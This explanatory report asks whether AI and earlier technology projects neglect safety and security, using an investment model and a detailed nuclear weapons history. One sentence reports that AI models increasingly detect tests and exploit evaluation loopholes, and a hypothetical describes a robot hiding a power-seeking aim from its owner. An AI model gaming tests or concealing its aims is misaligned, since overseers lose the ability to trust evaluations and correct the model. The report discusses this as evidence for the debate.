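# Are safety and security neglected in AI and other new-technology projects? The evidence

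## The claim and how it can be tested

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from history that projects building powerful new technologies rarely do serious work on safety or security, and that AI companies are repeating the pattern. Supporters and critics of this claim cite precedents from the first atomic bomb projects, early gene-splicing research and the early internet. If the claim is true, AI developers will need outside pressure before they take enough care. Otherwise, customers, lawsuits and ordinary regulation may be largely enough.

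### What the claim could mean

The claim is usually too vague to test because people use the same words for at least three different complaints. Some mean that the safety effort is small in absolute terms, such as a few hundred people for a whole industry. Others mean that the safety share, the part of a project's money, staff, publications or computing power that goes to safety, is small. Still others mean that the effort is less than the expected harm would justify, where expected harm is the size of each possible harm times its probability, with harm to outsiders counted in full. This report uses "neglect" only in the third sense.

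A project can spend a small share of its budget on safety without spending too little. Suppose a project with a budget of $1 billion spends 1% of it, $10 million, on safety. If the expected harm is $1 million, the project is wasting money. If the expected harm is $10 billion and there is useful safety work to buy, the same 1% is almost certainly too little.

Sometimes an organisation's own records show that it neglects a risk. *Secure Systems Development*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the British government's register of national risks. In 2017 pandemic influenza was at the top, with five points for severity and four for likelihood. Yet the government, like most others, spent much more of its resilience budget on terrorism, which ranked several places lower. We can call this neglect without an outside estimate of the danger, because the government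 had ranked the risks itself. Few of the cases below can be judged so easily.

Safety and security also need separate assessments, because a project may do well on one and badly on the other. Safety means preventing harm from accidents, design faults or a system's own unintended behaviour, such as a car's brakes failing because of a programming mistake. Security means preventing harm from people who attack, steal, sabotage or misuse a technology, such as a thief who copies the radio signal of a car's key and drives off. Anderson points out that an accident can open a system to attack and that an attack can make a system dangerous. Safety and security can also conflict, as when a carmaker must wait for a new safety certificate before it can fix a security hole.

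Most of the serious arguments that developers neglect safety are about externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who decide. For example, people who live beside a busy road breathe the exhaust, and the drivers do not pay them for it.

### Who makes the claim and who rejects it

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) make the most prominent statement of the claim for AI in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by twenty-five authors that *Science* published in May 2024. They write that humanity puts vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe, and they cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They argue that without strong oversight, competition may lead companies, militaries and governments to cut corners, "reaping the rewards of AI development while leaving society to deal with the consequences."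 They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

In that passage, only the phrase "given the stakes" connects the evidence about shares to the conclusion about neglect. Bengio and colleagues describe the figure of a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, but they offer no calculation that leads to a third rather than a tenth or a half. The figure could still be right, but it depends on a judgement about how large the danger is and how much research could reduce it. A reader who judges the danger smaller has no reason to accept it.

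80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses headcounts to argue that work on AI risks is neglected. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) reports its estimate that a few thousand people work mainly on the most important risks from advanced AI. By comparison, The Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000–4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. The field is therefore small in absolute terms, which matters to somebody choosing a career because an extra person usually adds more to a small field than to a crowded one. But the comparisons do not show how many people would be enough. To argue that more are needed, Qureshi relies on the scale of the possible harm and on the incentives of AI companies, which face pressure to move quickly "without fully accounting for the risks they impose on society."

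Others go much further. On the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page titled *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that even the more careful AI companies are reckless. It argues that observers think well of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, only because they compare it with other AI companies. On this view, evidence that one company does more than its rivals doesn't show whether it neglects safety.

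Developers can reasonably answer that customers do not want dangerous products. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that many of the company's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. If that is typical, a developer that skimps on safety loses sales, and competition encourages developers to be careful.

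Dario Amodei has not treated this as a complete account. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that, while still at OpenAI, he grew concerned that market incentives could undermine safety. By February 2026 he was admitting that his company struggled to balance safety with profits, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The argument from customers also leaves out harm to people who are not customers. A business that buys a chatbot notices when it invents facts, because the business suffers, but a customer who gets useful help with a cyberattack has no reason to complain.

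A more careful version of the market argument allows for this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread and come under control much as earlier ones did. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they think markets can reward safety where people can trace a harm to the company responsible and the law makes that company pay. They cite aviation and self-driving cars as cases where markets have rewarded safety, and social media as a case where they haven't. Narayanan told O'Reilly, the technical publisher, that safety "is amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and doesn't require extraordinary steps such as a pause. The self-driving example is open to dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns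 that without enough regulation and clear standards, self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market.

According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor regard an early period of "safety chaos" as normal for a new technology, with regulation catching up later. They can therefore accept that young projects neglect safety, but they reject the further claim that correction will come too late. Who is right depends on whether the first serious harm will be small enough to learn from, and whether anyone will see it coming. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* illustrates the difficulty with a household robot. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that tried to disempower its owner, so makers have a strong reason to prevent that. But if a robot could hide such an aim, the buyer and perhaps the maker would not know about it, so it would not hurt sales.

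A different objection is that caution already does too much harm. Its supporters argue that past technologies have mostly made life better, so each month of delay withholds cures and wealth from people who need them, and that the rules frightened governments write early tend to stay in force. Some also doubt the motives of people who urge caution. Briefly quotes the charge that Anthropic is "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerates danger to win rules that suit it. The worry about early rules has wide support. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

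### How much would be enough

Neglect means less effort than the expected harm would justify, so a test for it needs some idea of how much effort would be enough. Economists have worked this out most fully for computer security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data, such as a customer list. In the model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection, z is the extra spending, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. We can assume for simplicity that an attack is certain, so that v is the chance of a breach and L is the loss from one. In one simple version, spending z cuts the chance of a breach from v to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. If α is 1 per $1 million, the first million halves the chance of a breach and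 the second brings it down to a third of v, so each further million reduces it by less than the one before.

The firm wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending, and therefore minimises

vL/(αz + 1) + z.

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, which gives a best spending of

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

Let v be 0.4 and L be $10 million. Then vL is $4 million, the square root of 4 is 2, and the firm should spend $1 million. Now suppose the thieves would also use the stolen records to defraud the firm's customers of another $80 million, which the firm will never have to repay. The full loss is then $90 million, vL is $36 million, and the right spending is $5 million.

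| Spending on security | Chance of a breach | Firm's own expected cost | Expected cost to firm and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $4.0m | $36.0m |
| $1m | 20% | $3.0m | $19.0m |
| $5m | 6.7% | $5.7m | $11.0m |
| $10m | 3.6% | $10.4m | $13.3m |

A manager who stops spending at $1 million has made the right calculation for her firm. Going on to $5 million would raise the firm's expected cost from $3 million to $5.7 million, while saving the firm and its customers $8 million combined. Neglect in this sense requires only that someone else bear a loss, so it can happen without stupidity or malice. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) modifies the Gordon-Loeb model in this way, by adding outsiders' losses to the firm's. Competition between developers could push spending lower still, and several theorists have modelled this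 as a race.

In the bottom row of the table, the firm spends $10 million, which is too much even after it counts every customer, and everyone together is worse off than at $5 million. Someone who thinks caution costs too much can be read as placing AI in that row, particularly if z includes the benefits people lose through delay.

Gordon and Loeb also proved an upper limit on the best level of spending for two broad families of curves that describe how spending lowers the chance of a breach, v/(αz + 1)^β with β at least 1, and v^(αz + 1). For both, the best spending is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it added no protection. When β is 1, as in the example, the limit falls to 25%, and the best spending reaches it only when αvL equals 4, as it does in the example when only the firm's own losses are counted. When customers' losses are included, the best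 spending is $5 million, which is 14% of the $36 million at stake. It is also 125% of the $4 million that the firm itself stands to lose, so a firm that applied the 37% limit to its own losses alone could not spend that much.

This 37% is a fraction of the expected loss, while the third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues ask for is a fraction of a research budget, so the two are unrelated. The model can't be used to calculate a safety share without a figure for the size of the danger.

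The limit rests on assumptions that a new and dangerous technology is likely to break:

- The firm is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about the average outcome. A decision-maker who dreads a large loss should spend more.
- There are no new fixed costs, because the firm already has some security staff and systems in place. A young project often has to build its first safety team from nothing.
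- Spending works smoothly and with diminishing returns, along one of the two families of curves. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept to the general conditions of the model and still constructed an example in which the firm may need to spend up to 50%. So 1/e is not a universal law.
- The loss is finite and moderate. Gordon and Loeb say outright that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses.

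That last restriction rules out using the formula to decide how much to spend on precautions against a reactor accident or an escaped pathogen. Its structure still shows what the two sides would have to disagree about: the chance of harm, its size, who bears it, and how much good the next dollar does. The last gets too little attention. In the second family of curves, very vulnerable data cost so much to protect that the best amount to spend drops back to zero. With a loss of $400,000 and one plausible value of α, extra protection is worth buying only when v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. A project might therefore spend little on safety because nothing it could buy would help. That is a sound reason to save the money when the project is protecting a customer list, but it looks more like a reason to wait when the technology could kill many people. The model takes the project as given, so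 it has no option to delay or abandon it.

The inputs are also hard to obtain. Banks multiply the cost of each kind of loss by how often it happens in a year, and Anderson gives a typical table. Tellers who steal cash account for 200 incidents a year at $3,240 each, or $648,000, and a bank knows those figures well. A fraud on the international payments network would cost $50 million, and its listed frequency of 0.005 a year, or once in two centuries, is largely a guess. Anderson adds that consultants often adjust such guesses until the total justifies the largest security budget that is politically possible. The frequencies of the most important dangers from AI and engineered pathogens all have to be guessed too.

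### Four questions for every case

Nobody can calculate the right amount to spend on safety and security for the first atomic bomb or a frontier AI model and compare it with what the project spent. The claim has to be tested with more modest evidence. For every technology, we can ask what resources and authority safety and security had, when the work on them began, and what it achieved.

Resources are the easiest kind of evidence to count, but also the easiest to misread. They show what a project was willing to give up for safety, but not whether that was enough. A small share spent on safety may be enough when the danger is small or good design has removed it. Anderson describes a switch that reverses an electric motor. In one layout, if only one of the switch's two contacts moves, the battery short-circuits and may start a fire. Swapping the battery and the motor removes the hazard, because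 the same fault then does no worse than short out the motor. This change can cost nothing and would not appear in any safety budget. A large share can also mislead, since a company can count as safety research the reliability work it would have done anyway to please customers.

Authority means the power to delay, change or stop the work, and a large team may lack it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's project manager knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were a risk, and inspections had found damage after earlier flights. The contractor knew that cold made the danger worse. In Anderson's account, these concerns were never combined and never reached NASA's top management. More safety staff would probably not have helped if their warnings had stopped at the same level. Formal authority is also hard to interpret, because a veto that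 nobody ever used is equally consistent with a project that never needed it and one in which nobody dared to use it.

The starting date matters because late changes are expensive. Anderson holds that safety and security "have to be baked in from the beginning", and a project that considers them only when the design is fixed will have lost many of the cheap solutions. But an early start does not prove that the effort was good, because people who begin early have to guess which hazards will turn out to be real and may spend years on the wrong ones.

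Results are the weakest evidence of neglect when disasters are rare. An accident does not prove neglect. In the worked example, a firm that spends exactly the right $5 million still suffers a breach about one time in fifteen, and a firm that spends nothing avoids one six times in ten. Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful (spending the $5 million) or negligent (spending nothing). The observer should raise the chance of negligence to 86% after a breach, but lower it only to 39% if there is none. A clean record is even weaker evidence when disasters are rarer. If negligence raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, ten years without a catastrophe would lower the same observer's estimate only from 50% to 48%.

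Better evidence of results is something people can measure before a disaster, such as the hazards engineers found and fixed or the attacks a defence stopped. Such measurement is getting harder for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

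No single answer is enough to show that a project neglected safety or security. The case is strong when decision-makers had a specific warning and an affordable remedy at the time and set both aside. A percentage alone is weak evidence of neglect.

### Biases in the record and the choice of cases

The historical record is biased towards the claim in at least one way, because accidents lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, while little is written about a laboratory from which nothing has escaped. A search for examples will therefore find more failures than successes, whatever the true proportion.

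Hindsight has the same effect. After the shuttle broke up, the reports about damaged seals stood out from everything else the managers had received, no doubt including warnings about parts that never failed. A fair judgement depends on what the decision-makers knew, or could easily have found out, before the event. Anyone judging decades later already knows which warning was right, and trying to be fair only partly corrects for that.

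The effect of secrecy is harder to predict. Governments have hidden accidents, and companies have commercial reasons to hide weaknesses, but both also keep protective measures secret, because describing a defence helps attackers. A thin public record of security work may mean that little was done or that the work was kept secret.

Interested parties also supply figures about themselves. A developer that wants to look responsible will define "safety" broadly, while campaigners and funders who want to show that a field needs people have reason to define it narrowly. Counts vary widely even when nobody is trying to persuade. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* estimated that around 400 people were working directly to prevent an AI catastrophe, with a range from 200 to 1,000. Qureshi cites a 2025 count of 1,100, which included only organisations that call their work AI safety,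 and prefers a figure of a few thousand. Some of the difference comes from growth and some from differing definitions, but the totals alone do not show how much comes from each.

The cases are nuclear weapons, civil nuclear power, recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), research on dangerous pathogens, software, nanotechnology and the AI companies. All of them raised fears of harm well beyond the people doing the work, and all left enough of a public record for outsiders to examine. People on both sides of the debate also keep citing them as precedents for AI. Recombinant DNA is included partly because it is the standard counterexample to the claim that safety is neglected.

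The word "rarely" in the original claim describes technology projects in general. The seven cases here cannot confirm that frequency, because they are famous examples rather than a random sample. The selection probably leans towards neglect. Bengio and colleagues name aviation, medical devices and defence software as industries whose companies already make safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system keeps its risks within acceptable limits. None of those industries has its own case here, and a sample that represented them fairly would show less neglect. The selection also leaves out obscure projects that took no care and suffered no consequences, which biases it the other way by an unknown amount.

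The cases can still refute the strongest form of the claim, that neglect is inevitable, because one well-documented project whose members took serious care early on is enough to disprove it. They can also show which conditions accompanied serious effort, but the seven technologies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause. People in the later projects also knew about the earlier ones and sometimes tried to follow or avoid their example, so the cases are not fully independent tests.

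## Nuclear weapons from the Manhattan Project onwards

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, took security more seriously than almost any earlier technology project. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran it, divided the work into compartments so that people learned only what their own jobs required. Most workers at the huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons. The government also asked newspapers not to mention atomic research.

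Army agents on the Manhattan Project handled over 1,500 leaks of classified information, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless rather than deliberate. The figures leave out the spies the agents missed, and they come from a history the project wrote about itself.

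Secrecy also created a safety hazard. In his talk "Los Alamos from Below", the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the staff of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely keep in one place, because the army had not told them what it was for. The plant had uranium dissolved in water, which slows neutrons and so reduces the amount of uranium that can start a chain reaction. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to explain. Feynman was to say, if the army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the danger arose, and the army gave way.

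### The spies

At least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union despite the project's security measures. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a runaway chain reaction. He gave his Soviet contacts detailed information about the design, according to the Department of Energy. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, supplied data that confirmed and added to what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched parts of the implosion system. All three had access to the information because they needed it for their work, and they gave it to couriers. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

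The Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve* sums up the record as agents catching 1,500 small fry while "the big fish got away". That is slightly unfair, because the FBI and army intelligence did identify Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet spy, and they watched the Soviet officer who ran him, as Klehr and Haynes recount in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. Neither man went to prison for spying. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing, and the government would not reveal in court that it had been reading Soviet cables.

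Neglect here means making too small an effort for the danger, so a large effort that fails is not neglect. Groves wanted above all to keep the bomb from Germany, and there is no sign that German spies ever got near it. His clearest lapse was to accept Britain's assurance that the members of its mission were reliable, when one of them, Fuchs, had belonged to the German Communist Party. A separate American check would have taken very little effort, but it might not have helped, since British officers had seen reports of Fuchs's past and cleared him anyway.

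### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, Edward Teller asked a small group of theorists at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse with one another. If fusion released energy faster than the burning air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take the question to Arthur Compton, who was supervising the work at the time. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's reported reaction that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

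Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found the reaction extremely unlikely, and at Los Alamos Teller had Emil Konopinski work through it in more detail. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report known as LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that very hot air loses as radiation with the energy it gains from fusion, and called the ratio the safety factor:

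safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

The fire can spread only if the ratio, or safety factor, falls below 1. Even when the three physicists assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to believe, the lowest value was about 1.6. That was at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction. The physicists still called the falling safety factor "disquieting" and recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

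LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The earlier calculations had already satisfied the physicists. Before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

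In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton seemed to say that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976, writing that the physicists had found ignition impossible and that nobody had ever calculated such a probability. LA-602 supports him, since it contains a ratio of energies but no probability.

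The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere could still have been wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. An error of that size would not have led to atmospheric ignition, because the safety margin for a real bomb was far larger. But in both cases the people who wanted to build the bomb also checked the danger.

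The episode is good evidence against the strongest form of the neglect claim. A physicist raised a remote but catastrophic risk, his superiors took it seriously, and the project settled the question before anyone had a bomb to test.

### Radiation and the criticality accidents

Compton also set up a health division at the project's Chicago laboratory in 1942, months before the first reactor ran there. The division started from the limit an American advisory committee had recommended for X-ray workers in 1934, which was 0.1 roentgen a day (the roentgen measures exposure to X-rays and gamma rays). That limit allowed 30 roentgens over a working year of 300 days, about six times what American rules now allow, but it was the accepted standard at the time.

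Plutonium had no safety standard because chemists had only just discovered it. Glenn Seaborg, one of its discoverers, warned in January 1944 that it might be as dangerous in the body as radium. The project soon gave some of its first few milligrams to animal research, although the bomb designers wanted all of it. Between 1945 and 1947, as part of research meant to protect employees, doctors working with the project and its successor injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to find out how quickly the body gets rid of it. They put these patients at risk without their consent, mostly without telling them about the injections.

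Groves had soldiers ready to evacuate people living near the Trinity site, but nobody warned the residents beforehand, because the test was secret. Five days after the test Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 90 miles long, and that nobody should be living within 150 miles of another test. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the army, began testing in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas. It already had a remote site in the Pacific, and chose Nevada partly because it was more convenient. This looks much more like neglect than anything in the story of LA-602, and the people at risk had no say in it.

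The most dangerous work at Los Alamos was finding out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal blocks around a ball of plutonium. The blocks reflected neutrons back into the ball, so each one brought it closer to a chain reaction. Working alone at night, against the rules, he dropped a block onto the pile. He knocked it away, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

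The laboratory then required at least two people to be present, and engineers started designing equipment for working from a distance. Before it was ready, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment with the same ball of plutonium to seven other people in the room. He was holding a beryllium cap slightly open with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped and the cap closed. Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing such work by hand, and operators ran later experiments from about a quarter of a mile away.

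Slotin's death is hard to excuse. His colleagues had seen the same kind of experiment kill a man nine months earlier, and with the war over, they could have waited for the remote equipment. Externalities explain little of this, because Slotin took most of the risk himself. He had done the experiment many times without harm, which probably led him to underestimate the danger.

### Making finished weapons safe

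Crews of early bombers carried the nuclear core separately and inserted it only when they were about to use the bomb, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core permanently inside the weapon, which made it quicker to use. Safety then depended on how the weapon behaved in a fire or crash.

One protection came from the physics of implosion. The explosive around the core must go off at many points at once to squeeze it evenly, and a fire or an impact will normally set it off at only one. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if such a detonation releases almost no energy from a nuclear chain reaction. The explosion can still scatter plutonium over a wide area.

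Officials also tried early on to decide how much risk was acceptable. In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents, the journalist Eric Schlosser describes a 1955 army study that compared nuclear accidents with natural disasters. The study proposed accepting a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a hydrogen bomb would explode by accident in the United States, and 1 in 125 for a smaller atomic bomb. The army at least tried to weigh the expected harm, although it is hard to believe the public would have agreed to the second figure.

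On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute and went through most of its arming steps. In a 1969 memo that Schlosser obtained, the engineer Parker Jones credited one simple low-voltage switch with preventing a catastrophe. The other bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. Investigators found its switch in the armed position, though the impact had ruined the contacts.

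Jones worked at Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident. A kit was available, but the air force had not yet installed it. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for much of his career, knew of no procedure for checking whether units in the field installed such kits on time.

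Two later accidents spread plutonium abroad. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off, and the United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that the bomber was there to watch over an early-warning radar. If it had crashed into the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack. The air force cut back its routine airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons after Palomares, partly to save money, and stopped them after Thule.

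### Coded locks and the Walske criteria

The armed services installed one protection quickly. In December 1960 members of a congressional committee toured the American weapons that NATO allies would use in a war, and worried about who really controlled them. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, realised that a coded switch under development at Sandia could serve as a lock. Engineers called these locks permissive action links. By Stevens's account, some official studies concluded that guards were enough and locks were unnecessary, and the services insisted on "permissive" in place of the original "prescribed". But air force units had the first kits about seven months after funding became available, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO roles.

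The locks are a security measure that stops a thief or a disobedient officer from using a weapon. They are not designed to protect the weapon in a fire. They also did not cover every weapon. As late as 1990, the crew of an American missile submarine could physically launch its missiles without a code from outside.

Safety standards took longer. In the 1960s a typical requirement put the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation at no more than one in a million, but did not say whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the problem. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the chance that at least one would go off was about

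10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100.

No politician could defend that. In March 1968 Walske therefore issued new criteria for accidental detonations, the first two in the table below, and in April he sent a separate one for one-point safety:

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation in normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
| Nuclear detonation in a fire, crash or other abnormal event | 1 in a million per weapon, for each accident |
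| Nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT, if the explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in a million |

With 10,000 weapons, the first criterion brings the total risk from normal handling down to 1 in 100,000. Not long before these criteria, Stevens recalls, designers had accepted about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear yield from a detonation at one particular point in a weapon. They argued that a detonation there was itself a 1 in 1,000 event, and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Because the third criterion says "any one point", they could no longer count the low probability of a detonation at that particular point.

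In 1972, Sandia's main answer to the criteria was to seal the critical electrical parts of a weapon inside a barrier that stray current could not cross. Power could get in only through two switches called strong links. One closed in response to a coded signal from the crew, and the other in response to the weapon's motion in flight. A third part, the weak link, was essential to detonation and would fail in a fire before the strong links did. Tests suggested that an accident would defeat a single strong link less than once in a thousand times, so it would defeat both less than once in a million times if the two failed independently.

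### The argument over retrofits

The new system first entered service in 1977, in one type of bomb. Most weapons already in service lacked it, and Sandia's engineers spent years trying to change that.

Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, concluded that the older bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk. When he presented his proposal to Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, some objected that a recall would make the laboratory look imperfect, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the proposal to Washington anyway that November. Fowler asked the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over ten years and to replace four others. Until then, he wanted these weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

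Stevens describes the response as mostly delay in the form of further studies. Sandia's staff began showing visitors fire-damaged parts, including a charred circuit board, and by 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people. Stevens took part in this campaign and is not a neutral source, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. In 1985, a presidential task group found it "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984, even though engineers had identified safety improvements in 1973.

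The weapon that worried Sandia most was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers that waited on runways with their crews ready. If a bomber caught fire, its missiles might scatter plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion. Sandia's president wrote to the Energy Department about the general problem in early 1989 and received no answer. That April, Peurifoy happened to brief a visiting senator, John Glenn, who promised to raise the matter with the secretary of energy. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) that officials assured the Senate in May 1990 that all the weapons were safe, and that the directors of the three weapons laboratories then undercut that assurance. The Washington Post took up the story, and within weeks the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, removed the missile from the alert bombers.

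Congress asked three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to investigate the safety of American nuclear weapons. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that only 52% of the weapons had the modern electrical safety system, which the panel called relatively simple and inexpensive. Only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which is very unlikely to explode in a crash. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than previously thought. Serious problems had gone unattended for at least ten years after officials learned of them, and the panel saw no technical reason to delay fixing the electrical systems any further.

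Insensitive explosive was a harder choice because it gives only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight as ordinary explosive. When the navy chose the warhead for its Trident II missile in 1983, the safer explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10% of the range, or making each warhead somewhat less powerful. The navy kept the ordinary explosive, arguing that its missiles were well away from the public while crews handled them. The panel wanted the government to reconsider the decision but did not say it was wrong.

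Some critics thought the panel's remedies were poor value. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published in 1995 by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, argues that retiring weapons and changing how the military deploys them were the simplest and best ways to reduce the remaining risk. By then the government had resolved most of the panel's concerns, largely by retiring old weapons it no longer wanted after the Cold War. It is impossible to know how long the repairs would otherwise have taken.

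### What the clean record can prove

No accident has caused an American nuclear weapon to produce a nuclear yield. Kidder told Congress in 1990, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, that the nuclear safety record "has been perfect". This is partly thanks to the weapons' designers. At Palomares and Thule, the explosive in six hydrogen bombs went off but none produced a nuclear yield, which is what one-point safety is meant to ensure.

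But the record is far too short to confirm the Walske criteria. The Defense Department lists 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear detonation, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would have been 0.91³², or about 5%. The record is therefore good evidence against risks much above 9% per accident, but it can't be used to distinguish 1% from one in a million. To show with the same confidence, from experience alone, that the risk was below one in a million, the country would need about three million accidents without a detonation. Even the count of 32 overstates the evidence, because several early accidents involved bombs without their cores. The Drell panel, which praised the record, also said nobody could confirm such small risks for every contingency.

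### The four questions

Wartime security received large resources, but resources for everything else were uneven. In the 1960s a Sandia engineer, Tom Brumleve, wrote a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He found a large gap between the number of staff working on safety and the number working on reliability, which means making sure that weapons go off when they should. Managers withdrew the paper and kept one copy on file. But the argument it caused contributed to a wider review, and Sandia set up a weapon safety department soon afterwards. Money was probably not the main obstacle to the later retrofits. The fund for improving old weapons gave priority to building new ones, and the Drell panel thought the government could correct this without enlarging the nuclear weapons programme.

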